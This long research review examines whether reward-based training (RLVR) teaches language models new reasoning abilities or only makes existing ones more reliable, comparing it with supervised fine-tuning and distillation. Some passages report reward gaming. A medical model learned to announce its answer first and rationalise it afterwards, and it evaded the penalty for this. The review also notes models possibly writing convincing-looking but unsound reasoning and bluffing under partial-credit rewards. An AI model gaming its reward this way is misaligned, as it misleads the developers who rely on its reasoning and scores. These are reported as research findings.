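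The same mechanism stops working when the model succeeds every time. After 400 steps in the study's own training run, the model answered most training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, but the median share of those correct answers with sound reasoning was only about 0.7. When all the answers are correct, GRPO no longer favors the ones with sound reasoning. The study's main weakness is that it relies on a model to judge the reasoning. The judge may miss errors, and RLVR may partly have taught the trained model to write traces that look convincing.

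### Gains hidden in an average

A falling pass@256 can also hide new successes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that if a model solves a problem once in 8 attempts, and its true success rate is anywhere near 1/8, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 1. Further training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries and so lower pass@256 on other problems.

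Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through the MATH training set. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their rewards were −1 for failure and +1 for success. With these rewards, a group of failures still makes the failed responses less probable and other responses more probable, unless the algorithm subtracts the group's average, as GRPO does. This can help the model find a rare solution, but it doesn't show it what the solution looks like.

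### Longer training and combined skills

Longer training has given mixed results. According to *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a method called ProRL extended reinforcement learning to thousands of steps and kept improving the model's reasoning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that the researchers behind ProRL believe it let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed even after many attempts.

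*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) is closer to the sceptics' view. Much of the early gain in its experiments came from learning the required answer format. Training for another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper treats as a modest but real gain in reasoning. A separate test used 29 school problems that a small base model got wrong with its most probable response but got right after RLVR. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but they were not very hard for it, since it solved them 23.5% of the time on average.

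The better evidence for new abilities comes from skills that build on simpler ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned individual functions such as $f$ and $g$ but never saw the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings.

A model needs the simpler skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that SFT on about 18,000 examples of the component skills was enough to prepare a model for reinforcement learning on the combined task, while the same amount of SFT on the combined task was not. But practising the components alone is not sufficient. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that rewards on component tasks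 did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks, whereas rewards on combined tasks did, and mostly preserved or improved performance on the components.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. After training on such pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems. These figures are averages over single attempts, so they don't show whether the model could already solve the chains occasionally.

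*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training questions were just beyond what the model could reliably do. Standard mathematics tests don't meet the first condition, because pretraining data contain much similar material.

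*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the dispute as open. The evidence supports the sceptics on standard RLVR with familiar kinds of mathematics, where greater reliability explains most of the gain. But it counts against the stronger claim that rewards can never produce new abilities. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a sceptic can call a new combination of old skills an existing ability. Most of these experiments used models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest models.

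### How rare solutions become common

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) follows the strengthening process step by step in a task simple enough to analyse. The model receives a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product, known as the parity. For −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, the answer is −1. A short solution states only this answer, while a long one gives the running products: −1, +1, +1, −1, −1.

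The long solution is easy to learn, because each step multiplies just two numbers. The short one is very hard, because changing any single input reverses the answer, so no part of the list gives a useful hint. Let $q$ be the share of long solutions in the pretraining data. The model soon learns to write long, correct solutions with probability $q$. The rest of the time it writes a short one and guesses, which is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore

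$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

If the model always writes its most probable token, it does worse. Suppose $q$ is 25%. A long solution always starts with the first input, and a short answer matches that input half the time, so the first input is the most probable opening, at 62.5%. After that opening, the probability of continuing is 0.25 / 0.625, or 40%, so the model stops and is right half the time. Continuing becomes more probable than stopping once $q$ is above one third. With lists of 50 numbers and a share of 25%, models were still at chance after pretraining on more than ten million examples.

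Reinforcement learning changes the share. The simplest version that Tsilivis and colleagues analyse is filtered SFT on the model's own correct responses, repeated with fresh responses each round. Every long solution passes, but only half of the short guesses do, so the new share is

$$q' = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)/2} = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

Each round doubles the odds of a long solution. The table starts from a 1% share of long solutions and assumes that the model reproduces each new mixture exactly.

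| Round | Share of long solutions | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy with most probable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 53.7% | 50% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 62.2% | 50% |
| 6 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 100% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 95.6% | 100% |

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for a simple type of model, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds. In experiments with transformers, the architecture behind language models, GRPO had the same effect. The responses also became longer, as they do when real models are trained with RLVR.

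Multiplication gave a similar result. A small model was trained from scratch on five-digit multiplication, with full working in 25% of the examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy from almost zero to 100%, measured with the model always choosing its most probable next token. With seven-digit numbers and working in only 10% of the examples, the model never learned the long solutions in pretraining, and reinforcement learning couldn't succeed.

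Both sides can cite these results. The sceptics are right that the model could already write the long solution, and that rewards can't strengthen an ability the model lacks. But "only strengthening" understates a change from chance to perfect accuracy, which millions more pretraining examples had failed to produce. This change greatly benefits a developer who needs one dependable answer.

An experiment with school mathematics also gave a hint of something beyond this process. A pretrained 3-billion-parameter model went through SFT on a mixture with few worked solutions. When it was then trained with rewards, it quickly matched and then passed the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on complete worked solutions, and its later responses no longer resembled the SFT data. Tsilivis and colleagues think it was drawing on its pretraining.

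### Gold answers for questions the model always fails

If rewards can't help with a question that the model always fails, a developer can supply a gold answer for it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on questions of varying difficulty in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*. Reinforcement learning did better on questions that the model already solved in at least 3 of 8 attempts. SFT did better on questions that the model failed all 8 times, but it also made the model fail some questions it had previously got right.

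Their method, ReLIFT, runs GRPO and sets aside the questions on which all 8 responses fail. It obtains a gold answer for each, discards any with a wrong final result, and does one SFT step whenever it has enough for a batch. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracies on six tests were as follows.

| Training | Gold answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 46.9% |
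| SFT | 46,000 | 49.0% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46,000 | 50.7% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 8,640 | 50.8% |
| ReLIFT | 8,640 | 52.6% |

When Ma and colleagues used gold answers for random questions outside the hardest group, accuracy fell to 45.5%, below reinforcement learning alone. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that ReLIFT was a form of distillation in these experiments, because the gold answers came from DeepSeek-R1. They did not test answers written by human experts.

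Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used even fewer gold answers and measured the effect at large k. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 responses per question, chose 20 questions near the limit of the model's ability, ran SFT on a teacher's traces for those questions, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This fits the sceptics' diagnosis, because the limit moved when training included text from outside the model.

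ReLIFT needs gold answers for whichever questions turn out to be too hard. Yan, Schwing and Wang designed FEST for a developer who can't get gold answers on demand and has only 128, chosen at random. FEST uses each gold answer as the preferred response in a DPO-style comparison and the model's own response as the rejected one. A comparison counts for less as the model favours the gold answer more, which limits memorisation. On all other questions, the model learns from answer keys through GRPO.

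With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 128 random examples, the better version of FEST averaged 42.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 39.8% for reinforcement learning alone. Two other random sets of 128 gave 41.3% and 41.2%, so the usual gain may be nearer 1.5 points. Plain SFT on the original 128 examples, with a similar declining weight, added almost nothing to reinforcement learning. A set that small can hardly contain the missing solutions to thousands of questions. The model more likely learns general habits of reasoning from it, and pass@8 rose only from 59.7% to 61.1%.

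Yan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning alone, with a higher learning rate, matched ReLIFT trained with the full set of gold answers. Part of ReLIFT's reported lead may therefore be due to a poorly tuned baseline.

### An experiment to separate ability from reliability

No number of failed attempts proves that a model lacks an ability, because a language model gives every possible text some small probability. After 10,000 failures, one can only say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.03%. Chance also makes some problems look newly solvable. If a model solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts in a test, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in a second test of 256 attempts without any training in between.

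A clearer experiment would use a model whose pretraining data the researchers control. They could teach it to add and to multiply single digits, but leave out every example of long multiplication. They would then reward it for correct final results on two- and three-digit numbers, without giving it gold answers, and test it on five-digit numbers. Guessing would be useless because the product can have ten digits. A program could also check each line of the working.

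The untrained model would get two sets of 10,000 attempts at every test problem, to measure how much the results vary by chance. A second copy would go through SFT on the untrained model's correct responses to the smaller problems. If the rewarded model solved most five-digit problems with sound working, and neither comparison model solved any, it would have gained a new ability in any useful sense. If it solved only problems that the untrained model also solved occasionally, it would have become more reliable.

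## Whether rewards still help when gold answers are already available

If the expense of writing gold answers were the only reason for reward training, it should add nothing once a developer has those answers. The other explanations predict some benefit even then. A fair test would train a model on the gold answers, continue training a copy of it with rewards on the same questions, and compare the two. Few published comparisons do exactly this. Some start both methods from the untrained model, and others give the reward stage extra questions. The reported gains range from a fraction of a percentage point to about 15 points.

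### A preregistered test that found almost no gain

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, came close to the fair test. They generated 1,877 tasks about faults in AI training runs. In each task, the model reads the settings and log excerpts from a failed run. It then names the fault, calculates quantities such as the true batch size, and corrects the settings. A program checks each part and gives partial credit, so scores run from 0 to 1. The task generator supplies a perfect gold answer for every task.

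Sagtani and Garg originally planned to compare SFT with GRPO, starting both from the same 3-billion-parameter model. In a pilot, one pass of SFT through 1,200 gold answers raised the score on a hard set from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO raised it only to 0.314. They therefore asked instead what GRPO adds after SFT. Before the main run, they committed in writing to the statistical tests and to the wording they would use for effects of different sizes.

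| Training | Hard tasks | Out-of-domain tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO, 60 steps | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The planned comparisons covered tasks with calculated quantities or interacting faults, where the researchers expected any gain to appear. On a 100-point scale, GRPO after SFT produced no detectable gain on the hard set, adding 0.22 points (95% confidence interval −0.06 to +0.51). On the out-of-domain set, it added 0.33 points (+0.02 to +0.68).

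The model still had room to improve, since its score on the hard set was about 17 points short of perfect. Sagtani and Garg hypothesize that GRPO couldn't learn from the remaining errors because they varied too little. They sampled three responses to each task, and on 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the model had not mastered, all three got the same score. The model was apparently missing the same part each time, which left GRPO no difference in score to learn from. If they are right, SFT had removed the variation that rewards depend on. The hypothesis could be tested on tasks with more variable errors.

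A simpler explanation is that the reward stage, which used 7,680 responses in total, was too small. The same 60 steps added only 1.6 points to the untrained model, which had 69 points to gain, so they were unlikely to add much after SFT. The study also used one small model, one training run per method and perfect gold answers, and its out-of-domain tasks differed from the training tasks in wording and parameters rather than in subject. Even so, a developer who can get perfect gold answers almost free should use them first, then judge any reward stage against the SFT model. The full sequence beat the untrained model by 51.8 points on the out-of-domain set, but nearly all of that gain came from SFT.

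### Consistent but small gains from a shared source

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a more consistent benefit. They trained four models that read images and text. For SFT they used about 50,000 reasoning traces written by larger models, and for reinforcement learning they used about 30,000 questions from the same collections. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of mathematics with images.

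| Model | Untrained | GRPO only | SFT only | SFT, then GRPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 31.4% | 33.0% | 34.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 50.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 47.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 54.2% | 53.6% | 55.2% | 55.9% |

When applied after SFT, GRPO added 1.6 to 2.5 points and DAPO added 1.7 to 5.0. In Ma and colleagues' experiment on text problems, reinforcement learning after SFT added 1.7 points. The gain appears in all eight comparisons, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it is much smaller than what either method adds to most untrained models.

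The strongest of the four models scored 56.0% with DAPO and no SFT. For weaker models, which seldom produced a correct response, SFT alone worked better than reinforcement learning alone. SFT on 2,000 examples also matched reinforcement learning on 20,000. In some GRPO runs, the training reward kept rising while accuracy on one of the tests fell.

### Memorising and generalising

Yu and colleagues were partly responding to a well-known slogan, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which is the title of a paper by Chu and colleagues (2025). Chu's team trained models on an arithmetic card game and on navigation through street images, then tested them under changed rules and on unfamiliar images. Models trained with rewards adapted to both changes, while models trained with more SFT kept applying the rules they had seen in training.

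Reinforcement learning in these experiments started from a model that had already been through SFT, which the model needed to produce responses in a stable format. The experiments therefore compare two ways of continuing after SFT, and the results support the view that imitation has the wrong objective. Gold answers written under one set of rules don't indicate which parts of a solution depend on those rules.

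Later papers disagree about how general the result is. When Yu and colleagues trained models on questions with images and tested them on text-only questions, SFT transferred better than GRPO. They conclude that generalisation after SFT depends heavily on the gold answers, and that traces very unlike the model's own writing can badly damage it. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalises better but tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. If filtering can close it, part of the problem lies in the choice of examples rather than in imitation itself. The slogan fits the two tasks with changeable rules better than it fits SFT in general.

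### The same gold answers as targets and as rewards

A developer can also use gold answers without training the model to reproduce them. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) had the model write eight responses to each of 100,000 instructions with gold answers, and rewarded each response for being similar in meaning to the gold answer. A separate embedding model turned each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the reward was high when the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. A good response can therefore earn almost the full reward even if its wording differs from the gold answer.

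On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests in which another model judges the responses, a 7-billion-parameter model won 21.0% of comparisons after SFT alone and 26.3% after training on similarity rewards alone. SFT followed by similarity rewards gave 30.7%, so the rewards added 9.7 points even though the model had already trained on the same gold answers.

The results on 18 standard benchmarks were less even. With the smaller of two embedding models, similarity rewards beat SFT on 9 to 16 of them, depending on the model and the dataset. Some of these wins occurred because SFT had made the model worse. In one case, SFT lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 81.5% to 73.5%, while similarity rewards raised it to 83.2%. Applying the rewards after SFT raised accuracy only to 76.3%. The gold answers may have been worse than what the model could already write. SFT also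 used a learning rate at least ten times that of reward training, which would disrupt existing abilities more.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a more selective reward in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. A language model picked out the keywords that carry a gold answer's main points, which make up about 15% of its text. It also wrote small programs to test features such as length and formatting. A response scores well if it contains the keywords in the right order and passes the style tests. The table gives average scores on five tests of open-ended requests.

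| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| SFT on 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT on 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Reward for overlapping phrases, 10,000 prompts | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Reward for keywords and style, 10,000 prompts | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The keyword reward did slightly better than SFT did with ten times as many prompts. The saving in gold answers was less than tenfold, because the reward used three for each prompt, or 30,000 in all. The reward based on overlapping phrases also used gold answers, but it did worse than SFT on the same prompts. The benefit of reinforcement learning therefore depended on a reward that captured what makes an answer good.

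Both methods use another model, either to measure similarity or to choose the keywords. Neither reward verifies that a response is correct, so the results apply more to instructions and style than to mathematics.

### Counterexamples that only look right

A study of false theorems shows more clearly what imitation can miss. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) removed one condition from each of a set of true theorems and kept the resulting statements that were false. For example, every bounded sequence that never decreases settles towards a limit. Without the words "never decreases", the statement is false. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on is a counterexample, because it is bounded but doesn't settle towards a limit.

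The model has to write the object as a line of code, and a program checks both requirements in about a tenth of a second. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checkers and the gold answers. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the checkers' verdicts by hand and agreed with 97.7% of them.

Zouak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 gold answers, then used GRPO to train it on 3,506 other false statements. They tried one reward that gives partial credit for each condition the proposed counterexample meets, and another that depends only on whether it breaks the conclusion. They tested the models on 201 false statements and, separately, on 347 true theorems.

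| Measure | Untrained | SFT | Then GRPO, partial credit | Then GRPO, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample, one attempt | 30% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Valid counterexample, pass@8 | 49% | 64% | 68% | 67% |
| True theorems recognised, training prompt | 27% | 0% | 34% | 65% |
| True theorems recognised, direct question | 36% | 21% | 73% | 84% |

SFT taught the model the form of a counterexample, raising the share of responses in the required format from 45% to 100%. But the share of objects that only looked like counterexamples, meeting every remaining condition without breaking the conclusion, also rose from 1% to 31%. The model also lost the ability to recognise when no counterexample exists. When asked directly, it called 70% of the true theorems false. The same collapse on the training prompt appeared in all four repetitions and in a second family of models.

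Reinforcement learning repaired much of this, even though its training questions contained no true theorems either. The two rewards produced equally good counterexamples but very different behaviour on true theorems, which the scoring rules may explain. Under partial credit, an object that fails to break the conclusion can still earn up to 0.35, while declining to give one loses 0.20, so an attempt is always worthwhile. Under the all-or-nothing rule, both earn 0 and unreadable code loses 1, so bluffing has no advantage over declining. The model declined on 10% of the false statements after all-or-nothing training, 2% after partial-credit training and none after SFT.

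The pass@8 row fits the sceptics' view. SFT raised pass@8 by 15 points, and rewards added only 3 or 4 more. Rewards also raised success on a single attempt by 15 points, so most of their benefit on false statements was greater reliability.

The study is an imperfect test of rewards against imitation because the reward stage used new questions, more than 1,000 of which had confirmed gold answers that a longer SFT stage could have used. Zouak and colleagues accept that a few true theorems among the SFT examples would probably also have prevented the collapse. But a developer has to notice that cases are missing before adding them, and here rewards largely made up for the omission even though the kind of question stayed the same.

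### DeepSeek-R1: rewards before gold answers

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) suspected that human solutions would limit a model, partly because people often leave out the steps in which they check and reconsider their work. They therefore trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, using GRPO without any SFT. The reward depended on a correct final result and on the required format. The run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million responses in total.

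Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses became longer, and the model increasingly checked its results and tried other approaches, although it had not been trained on gold answers that demonstrated this. This is strong evidence that a developer doesn't need gold answers when the pretrained model is good enough. The base model may still have seen similar answers, since its pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether this mattered, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released before the first reasoning models. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

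R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers alternated gold answers and rewards:

1. SFT on a few thousand examples. These were correct responses from R1-Zero, which annotators and another DeepSeek model had rewritten in a more readable style.
2. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks, plus a small reward for keeping to one language.
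3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were correct reasoning traces from the model at the end of step 2, and the rest covered writing and other general tasks.
4. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks for reasoning, and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
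| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Rewards added 15 points on AIME after the small SFT stage, but only 1.7 after the large one. The gold answers in step 3 came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so they carried over the results of the earlier reward training. The smaller gain is therefore not clear evidence that more gold answers leave less for rewards to improve, as the cost explanation predicts. The final stage made its largest difference on open-ended requests, where it used reward models for the first time.

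After training on gold answers in step 1, the model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, which had learned only from checks, but it was much worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker mathematics to the small number of examples. They consider both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning indispensable, because rewards work badly for tasks that have no reliable check, such as creative writing.

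### Small models that learned more from copying

Once R1 existed, its responses could serve as gold answers for other models. Guo and colleagues used the 800,000 examples from step 3 to fine-tune several smaller models without reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly with rewards for more than 10,000 steps.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | LiveCodeBench |
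|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on DeepSeek's examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Imitation beat direct reinforcement learning by more than 25 points on AIME, so training on gold answers is not always a mistake. Rewards still contributed to this result, because the gold answers came from a much larger model trained with them. That model could find solutions that the small one would rarely have reached alone. In early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, direct reinforcement learning had produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. The distilled models were trained only with SFT, and Guo and colleagues expected that adding rewards could substantially improve them further.

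Distillation makes gold answers much cheaper. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so at the \$15 per million tokens assumed earlier for sampling, each costs about 8 cents to generate, not counting discarded attempts. An expert's hour at \$60 costs about 750 times as much. With a suitable teacher model, a developer can get a gold answer for less than it would cost to sample the many responses reinforcement learning needs for the same question.

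### Scoring the student's own responses

On-policy distillation avoids the exposure bias of ordinary distillation. The student writes a response, and the teacher calculates how probable it would have found each token. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is ln(0.9/0.5), or +0.59, and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30, and training makes the token less probable. Training stops changing the student once the two models agree. The method needs neither an answer key nor a written gold answer.

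Each token has its own score, so the scores show where a solution goes wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning get the largest penalties. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because it is predictable from the tokens before it.

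On-policy distillation can take much less computing than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from Qwen3's developers, who first brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 55.0% on AIME 2024 by ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

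Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment on its own training service. A student model scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 of another model's responses, and 70% after about 150 further steps of on-policy distillation. The researchers estimated that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation took a ninth of the computation if the extra examples already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to generate them. Both ratios depend on extending a trend well beyond the measured range.

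Another Thinking Machines Lab experiment separates the computation needed to find a solution from the computation needed to copy it. The lab trained a model with rewards for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. Since the two models had the same size and starting point, the teacher's only advantage was that it had already been through reinforcement learning. The lab concludes that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation on search. The ratio leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, so a developer who has to train one first would not save computation.

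By 2026 this kind of distillation had become a standard stage of training. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the laboratories that use it all say they do so because the student gets feedback on every token.

### What a check adds to a teacher

Checking the student's answers may still help even when a teacher gives feedback on every token. The teacher rates each token by what it would have written, but the student has to finish the response. Suppose a student uses a simple method 60% of the time and succeeds with it half the time, and uses an elegant method 40% of the time and succeeds with it 20% of the time. Its overall success rate is 38%. A teacher that is good at the elegant method may prefer it 90% of the time. If the student copies that preference before it gets better at the method, its success rate falls to 23%.

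*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen in general and proposes a remedy that uses a checker to reweight the teacher's feedback on individual tokens. When the student's response is correct, positive feedback gets more weight and negative feedback gets less. When the response is wrong, the weighting is reversed. On seven mathematics tests, this raised average accuracy over ordinary on-policy distillation by 3.5 points for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and by 2.4 points for one with 4 billion. The gain on programming tests was 1.6 points.

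The difficulty of writing answers can't explain these gains, because the student already had the teacher's guidance on every token. The gains are about as large as those Yu and colleagues found when rewards followed SFT. The teacher in the mathematics experiments was itself trained with GRPO, so rewards contributed to both the teacher's training and the student's.

### When a stronger model is available and when it is not

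A stronger model can easily supply gold answers only if it solves the task often enough, though a checker can filter out its failures. On-policy distillation also requires the stronger model's token probabilities, which a developer can always obtain if the model is openly released. Under these conditions, distillation followed by a shorter stage of reinforcement learning is probably the best use of a limited budget.

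A laboratory training the strongest model in its field has no stronger model to learn from. It can pay experts to write answers, or it can let the model search for solutions and use a checker to identify the correct ones. This search worked for R1-Zero, though it took millions of responses. The resulting solutions can then become gold answers, as R1-Zero's did in the first step of training DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA similarly used specialist copies of Super to teach a single model.

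A model can also learn from an earlier version of itself. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of company documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%. This kind of distillation can recover a lost skill, but it can't supply one that the earlier version never had.

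SIA-Lab, a joint laboratory of Tsinghua University and ByteDance, has tried to reduce the search needed to train a large model. Its method, Direct-OPD, applies reinforcement learning to a small model, then teaches a larger one how the small model's probabilities changed. In one test, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, while the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, already scored 56.7%. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the small model lowered the larger model's score to about 50%, whereas Direct-OPD, which copies only the changes from reinforcement learning, improved it.

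## Evidence from medicine, where exams supply the answer key

In medicine, as in mathematics, answers are easier to check than to write. A physician needs time to write out the reasoning behind a decision, while licensing exams have already produced thousands of questions with the correct option marked. One question from MedQA, a collection based on the US licensing exam, describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has had burning on urination for a day, but no fever or tenderness over the kidneys. The options are (A) ampicillin, (B) ceftriaxone, (C) ciprofloxacin, (D) doxycycline, (E) nitrofurantoin and (F) none of the above. MedQA supplies only the letter of the correct option, so the gold answer below is an illustration.

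| | What it looks like for this question |
|---|---|
| Gold answer | "Burning without fever or kidney tenderness suggests a bladder infection, which needs treatment in pregnancy. Doctors generally avoid ciprofloxacin and doxycycline in pregnancy because they might harm the fetus. Many of the bacteria responsible resist ampicillin, and ceftriaxone is an injection better kept for more serious infections. Nitrofurantoin tablets work in the bladder and are suitable at 22 weeks. The answer is E." |
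| Answer key | E |

### Training on option letters alone

In *MED-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used PPO, without any SFT, to train a 3-billion-parameter pretrained model on 10,178 MedQA questions and their answer keys. The model earned 1 for a correct letter, 0 for a wrong letter, and −1 for a response in the wrong format. On new MedQA questions, it did about as well as a copy trained with SFT. On 818 health questions from a different test, it was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the SFT copy.

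The SFT copy learned from option letters without written reasoning, so it answered at once, while the rewarded model reasoned first. The experiment compares two uses of the same answer key, so it can't show whether rewards are better than gold answers with written reasoning. It does show that a developer who has only an answer key can get more from it by using it for rewards.

The rewarded model also learned a shortcut midway through training. It started its reasoning with "The correct answer is C" and justified the choice afterwards. When the researchers penalised this, the model found other ways to reveal the answer early. They had not seen reports of this behaviour in mathematics or programming, and suspect that it arises because the prompt lists the possible answers. The model's reasoning stayed short, and unlike DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model never began to check its own work.

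### AlphaMed

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, applied GRPO to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They sorted the questions in three collections into six levels of difficulty, by how many of five attempts the model got right, and took 200 from each level. Training on 1,200 questions, with no written reasoning to imitate, raised accuracy on MedQA by up to 15.5 points. They then doubled the number of questions. The table gives average accuracy on six medical tests, where the original model averaged 50.8%.

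| Collection | Origin of the questions | 1,200 questions | 2,400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing exam | 58.96% | 59.88% |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 57.41% | 58.76% |
| PubMedQA | Generated automatically from research abstracts | 55.71% | 55.58% |

Training on more PubMedQA questions brought no benefit. A program had turned abstracts into more than 200,000 yes-or-no questions and guessed the answers from negative wording, so its answers are less reliable than an exam board's. The questions were also easy, and the reward levelled off after about 20 steps. For a growing number of questions, the model's responses were all right or all wrong, which gives GRPO no training signal.

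Even so, training on the first 1,200 PubMedQA questions raised the average score by about 5 points, so part of the improvement must come from something almost any question can teach, such as reasoning before answering. Training only on questions the model already got right five times out of five was also enough to beat HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model of the same size, on the hardest test. HuatuoGPT-o1 was trained with SFT on reasoning traces from GPT-4o, followed by reinforcement learning. These results fit the sceptics' view that rewards mostly strengthen what a model can already do.

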